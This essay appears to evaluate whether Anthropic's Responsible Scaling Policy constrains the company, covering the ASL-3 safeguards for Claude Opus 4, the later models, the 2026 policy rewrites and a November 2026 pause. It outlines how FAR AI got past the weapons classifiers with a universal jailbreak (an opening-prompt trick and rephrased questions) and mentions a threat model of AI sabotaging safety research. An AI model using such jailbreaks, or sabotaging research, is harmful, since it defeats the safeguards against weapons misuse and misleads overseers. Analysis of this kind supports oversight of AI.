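Even Anthropic's admirers thought ASL-3 was only a small burden on the company. Mowshowitz guessed that the classifiers added about 1% to computing costs, which may be too low. Opus 4 sold for five times the price of Sonnet, and if running costs are proportional to prices, the research version's 23.7% overhead would fall to about 5% on Opus 4. When Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked, he got only a few examples, including a joke about a meth lab. Customers annoyed by the blocking could also switch to Sonnet 4.

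Obeying a rule that demands little is weak evidence that a company would obey a more burdensome one. A harsher skeptic would add that the company may never have to obey a burdensome rule, because it can amend the policy or reinterpret the tests when it sees a conflict coming. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the security standard and launched the model the following week, which is at least compatible with that view.

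Supporters can reply that ASL-3 imposed little burden on Anthropic because the company had prepared for it. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and advance planning, and a policy that encourages planning should lead to a smooth launch. A painful delay would have meant that the preparation had failed. This is a fair point, but it makes the supporters' claim hard to test, because a policy that required nothing difficult would also lead to a smooth launch.

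A comparison with rivals slightly supports the view that the policy binds Anthropic. As far as Greenblatt could tell, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3, and their developers protected them much less. If so, not every leading developer was adopting such safeguards. But Anthropic's staff may worry more about these risks than their competitors do, which could explain both the strict policy and the safeguards.

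The remaining objection is that nobody outside Anthropic enforces the policy. Under version 2.2, the two executives who decide whether a model needs ASL-3 also decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic has committed to notifying the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2, but it does not need anyone's permission to proceed.

Mowshowitz reported that in an early outside test, the research group FAR AI found a universal jailbreak for Opus 4 in six hours. Adam Gleave of FAR AI said that a simple trick in the opening prompt got past the filter on requests, and that rephrasing a question usually got past the filter on answers. The test concerned chemical weapons, which the new classifiers did not yet cover, so FAR AI had not beaten Anthropic's main defense. But Anthropic itself had judged that covering biological weapons was enough to start with.

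When Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if the company can reverse it, the spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time" and pointed to its amendment process, which involves the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely replied that the trust was behind schedule. TIME had reported in 2024 that the trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

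Public scrutiny partly substitutes for a regulator. Greenblatt and Lovely could criticize the amendments because Anthropic had published them, and the company had promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep employees from raising safety concerns publicly. But this scrutiny depends on people with the time and knowledge to read footnotes. Greenblatt wrote that such criticism has drawbacks for him, and that he has kept some concerns about AI companies private for that reason. He wanted, at a minimum, outside audits and public risk assessments before anyone trusted policies like the RSP.

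## What later models and the 2026 rewrite of the policy add

Anthropic kept the provisional ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 and extended them to most later models, without settling whether Opus 4 had needed them.

### From provisional to standard

In September 2025, only the Opus 4 family had ASL-3 protections. By February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had them too, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in a series that covers all of the company's models. Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL-2.

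Anthropic's working rule was to apply ASL-3 to any model whose general abilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4, a model it had been unsure about. The company made that comparison with automated tests and saved its expensive planning trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. It never ran the trial on Opus 4.6, so its February 2026 table uses Opus 4's result from the year before.

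The automated scores kept rising. Anthropic's best models scored 0.89 and 0.912 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 rule-in threshold, and Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four parts of the laboratory-skills test. Anthropic still reported "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its successors, citing doubts about attackers' skills and about how well its tests reflect real laboratory work. It said only that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the policy's threshold.

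Haiku 4.5 raises the same doubt that Sonnet 4 did in 2025. It scored 0.76 on the first virology task, far above the 0.50 rule-out threshold, which the February table omits.

By July 2026, Anthropic had largely stopped trying to settle whether a model crosses the threshold. It wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that this is hard to say with full confidence. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the protections because the model was broadly more capable than earlier models the company had "conservatively treated" as having the ability. It added that exactly when a model crosses the threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place.

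Anthropic had also changed the threshold, which it now called CB-1. The threshold no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, because a lack of materials holds back attackers who want those more than a lack of knowledge does. The new definition also used the narrower phrase "create/obtain and deploy", which in 2025 had appeared only in the policy's summary table. No model seems to have lost its protections because of these changes.

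For Claude Mythos 5.1, a later and much stronger model, Anthropic wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", though with some uncertainty. It had said only that it would "treat" the earlier Mythos 5 that way. The firmer judgment came more than a year after the Opus 4 decision and doesn't show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The safeguards held up reasonably well. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no highly effective universal jailbreak that had become public, which was better than it had predicted at launch. Fixing the jailbreaks that testers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. By then it had also raised its top reward for a jailbreak to $45,000, given less priority to the slower monitoring of past conversations because it hadn't found it useful enough, and agreed to exempt up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company from the classifiers.

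Mowshowitz guessed in 2025 that Anthropic would later lower the protections, but it has not. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" ASL-3 for models that could give amateurs this kind of help.

### The laboratory trial

The most direct way to find out whether ASL-3 was needed would be to watch amateurs work in a real laboratory with and without AI. In September 2025, Anthropic described such a trial, which would test whether AI could help non-experts carry out expert-level laboratory work. Anthropic was co-sponsoring it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. The results of the control group, which would work without AI, would show how much of a barrier hands-on skill is.

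Five months later, Anthropic wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial", presumably the same one, and that "results remain ambiguous". The announcement included no figures. Anthropic said part of the problem is that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

An ambiguous result doesn't show whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, but under the 2025 rule it was a reason to keep them. The delay in getting that result is a good argument for the rule. If Anthropic had needed proof of danger before adding safeguards, it would have released Opus 4 and several successors without them while it waited for a study that proved inconclusive.

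### The threshold for automating AI research

In February 2026, Anthropic faced a similar decision about a different danger. Version 2.2 of the policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

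Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that keeping that model at ASL-3 had been "a non-trivial decision" and that Anthropic already expected to treat future models as ASL-4 for autonomy in practice.

On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

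The test scores did little to show whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. The model came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. Anthropic would have ruled the threshold out if the model had scored below 0.60 on another set, but it scored 0.613.

The clearest evidence in the model's favor came from a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether, with three months of work on its tools, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher. None thought so. They said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the context to set priorities. But the survey is a weak basis for ruling out that the model could do the job, because it was small and "probably" meant a chance of more than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would also have answered no.

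Anthropic seems to have been less strict with Opus 4.6 than it was with Opus 4 in May 2025. It refused to clear Opus 4 on an uplift score that was acceptable but close to the threshold, yet it cleared Opus 4.6 despite a score on the wrong side of a threshold.

A reasonable defense is that Anthropic's employees use its models for research every day and can judge directly whether a model could replace a colleague, whereas nobody at the company can observe an amateur building a weapon.

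Anthropic explained that it didn't want to rely on subjective judgments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by skewing the results of safety research. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as its determination.

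The report covered much of the same material as the affirmative case, so the outcome was close to what the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. But under version 2.2, doubt alone was supposed to count as crossing it. Anthropic instead concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold and chose its own precaution. That was responsible, but it meant the company still had discretion over what to do.

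### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic had described the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly in the second group, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still calls its existing safeguards ASL-2 and ASL-3, but it no longer defines future levels by lists of required controls. Its plans for better safeguards are now in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

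Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had responded by adding safeguards as a precaution, as it did for Opus 4, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking governments and competitors to do the same.

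Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety, and it thought the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. For example, it cited a RAND report that found protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the intent of the policy.

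Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy had required Anthropic to keep its own risks acceptable regardless of what anyone else did.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will also do so if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and if its own precautions fall short of theirs. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition applies.

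Oversight became stronger in other respects. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. They had no such vote before. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers.

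### Anthropic's verdict on its own policy

Anthropic counted ASL-3 among the old policy's successes. It wrote that the RSP "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards" and that the company had developed better classifiers "in order to comply" with the ASL-3 deployment standard. It also noted that some other companies had since adopted similar classifiers against biological weapons.

This is Anthropic's most direct statement that the rule changed its behavior, which is what binding means in the strict sense. However, Anthropic was praising its own policy in the post that announced a weaker one. I still give the statement some weight because Anthropic also admits several failures in that post, including that the thresholds had not produced much agreement about the risks.

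Skeptics can also quote the post, in which Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and that this might not remain true at higher levels. Anthropic then removed the higher requirements before any model triggered them. That fits the skeptics' 2025 argument that the company could amend a burdensome rule instead of obeying it. Anthropic replies that a promise doesn't protect anyone if the company can't keep it.

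A little evidence supports Karnofsky's view that public goals can push a company to improve. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all of its outside bounty hunters combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

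gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a LessWrong post, makes a different criticism and cites the Opus 4 decision as an early case of Anthropic acting without a threshold to trigger it. It argues that nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build a weapon from start to finish, so a company can always point to one missing step and conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Any safeguards the company adds are then voluntary. The summary proposes earlier warning levels tied to things a company can measure, such as how much faster people finish a task.

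This criticism fits the new policy's treatment of AI research much better than it fits the Opus 4 decision, because version 2.2 of the policy, which applied to Opus 4, required safeguards when the evidence was missing.

### The research threshold after the rewrite

Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, which Anthropic had found hard to rule out two weeks earlier, and kept only a much higher one. In version 3.4, the newest version, which took effect on July 8, 2026, a model meets the higher threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

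The burden of proof also changed. Anthropic now considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of these things is true, so doubt alone is no longer enough.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. As Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it put its best estimate just under two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

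METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

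Anthropic applied the stricter standard in May 2025 when it faced this kind of uncertainty. By August 2026 its rules no longer required that, and it did not treat "plausible" as enough reason to apply the stricter standard.

Anthropic changed its position on November 10, saying in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. A day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold.

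As in the 2025 decision, Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of waiting for proof, which Zinner considers important because the measurements lag behind the research. But under the old rule, Anthropic could not release Opus 4 without stricter protections. Meeting the research threshold instead commits Anthropic to plans such as keeping central records of its AI development and having AI check them for threats, and it requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models.

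### The delay of November 2026

Three weeks later, on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks.

These steps could cost Anthropic more than ASL-3 did, since they affect when it can train and sell its best models. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" first steps toward principles he wants legislated. The RSP lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, and the company used that discretion here.
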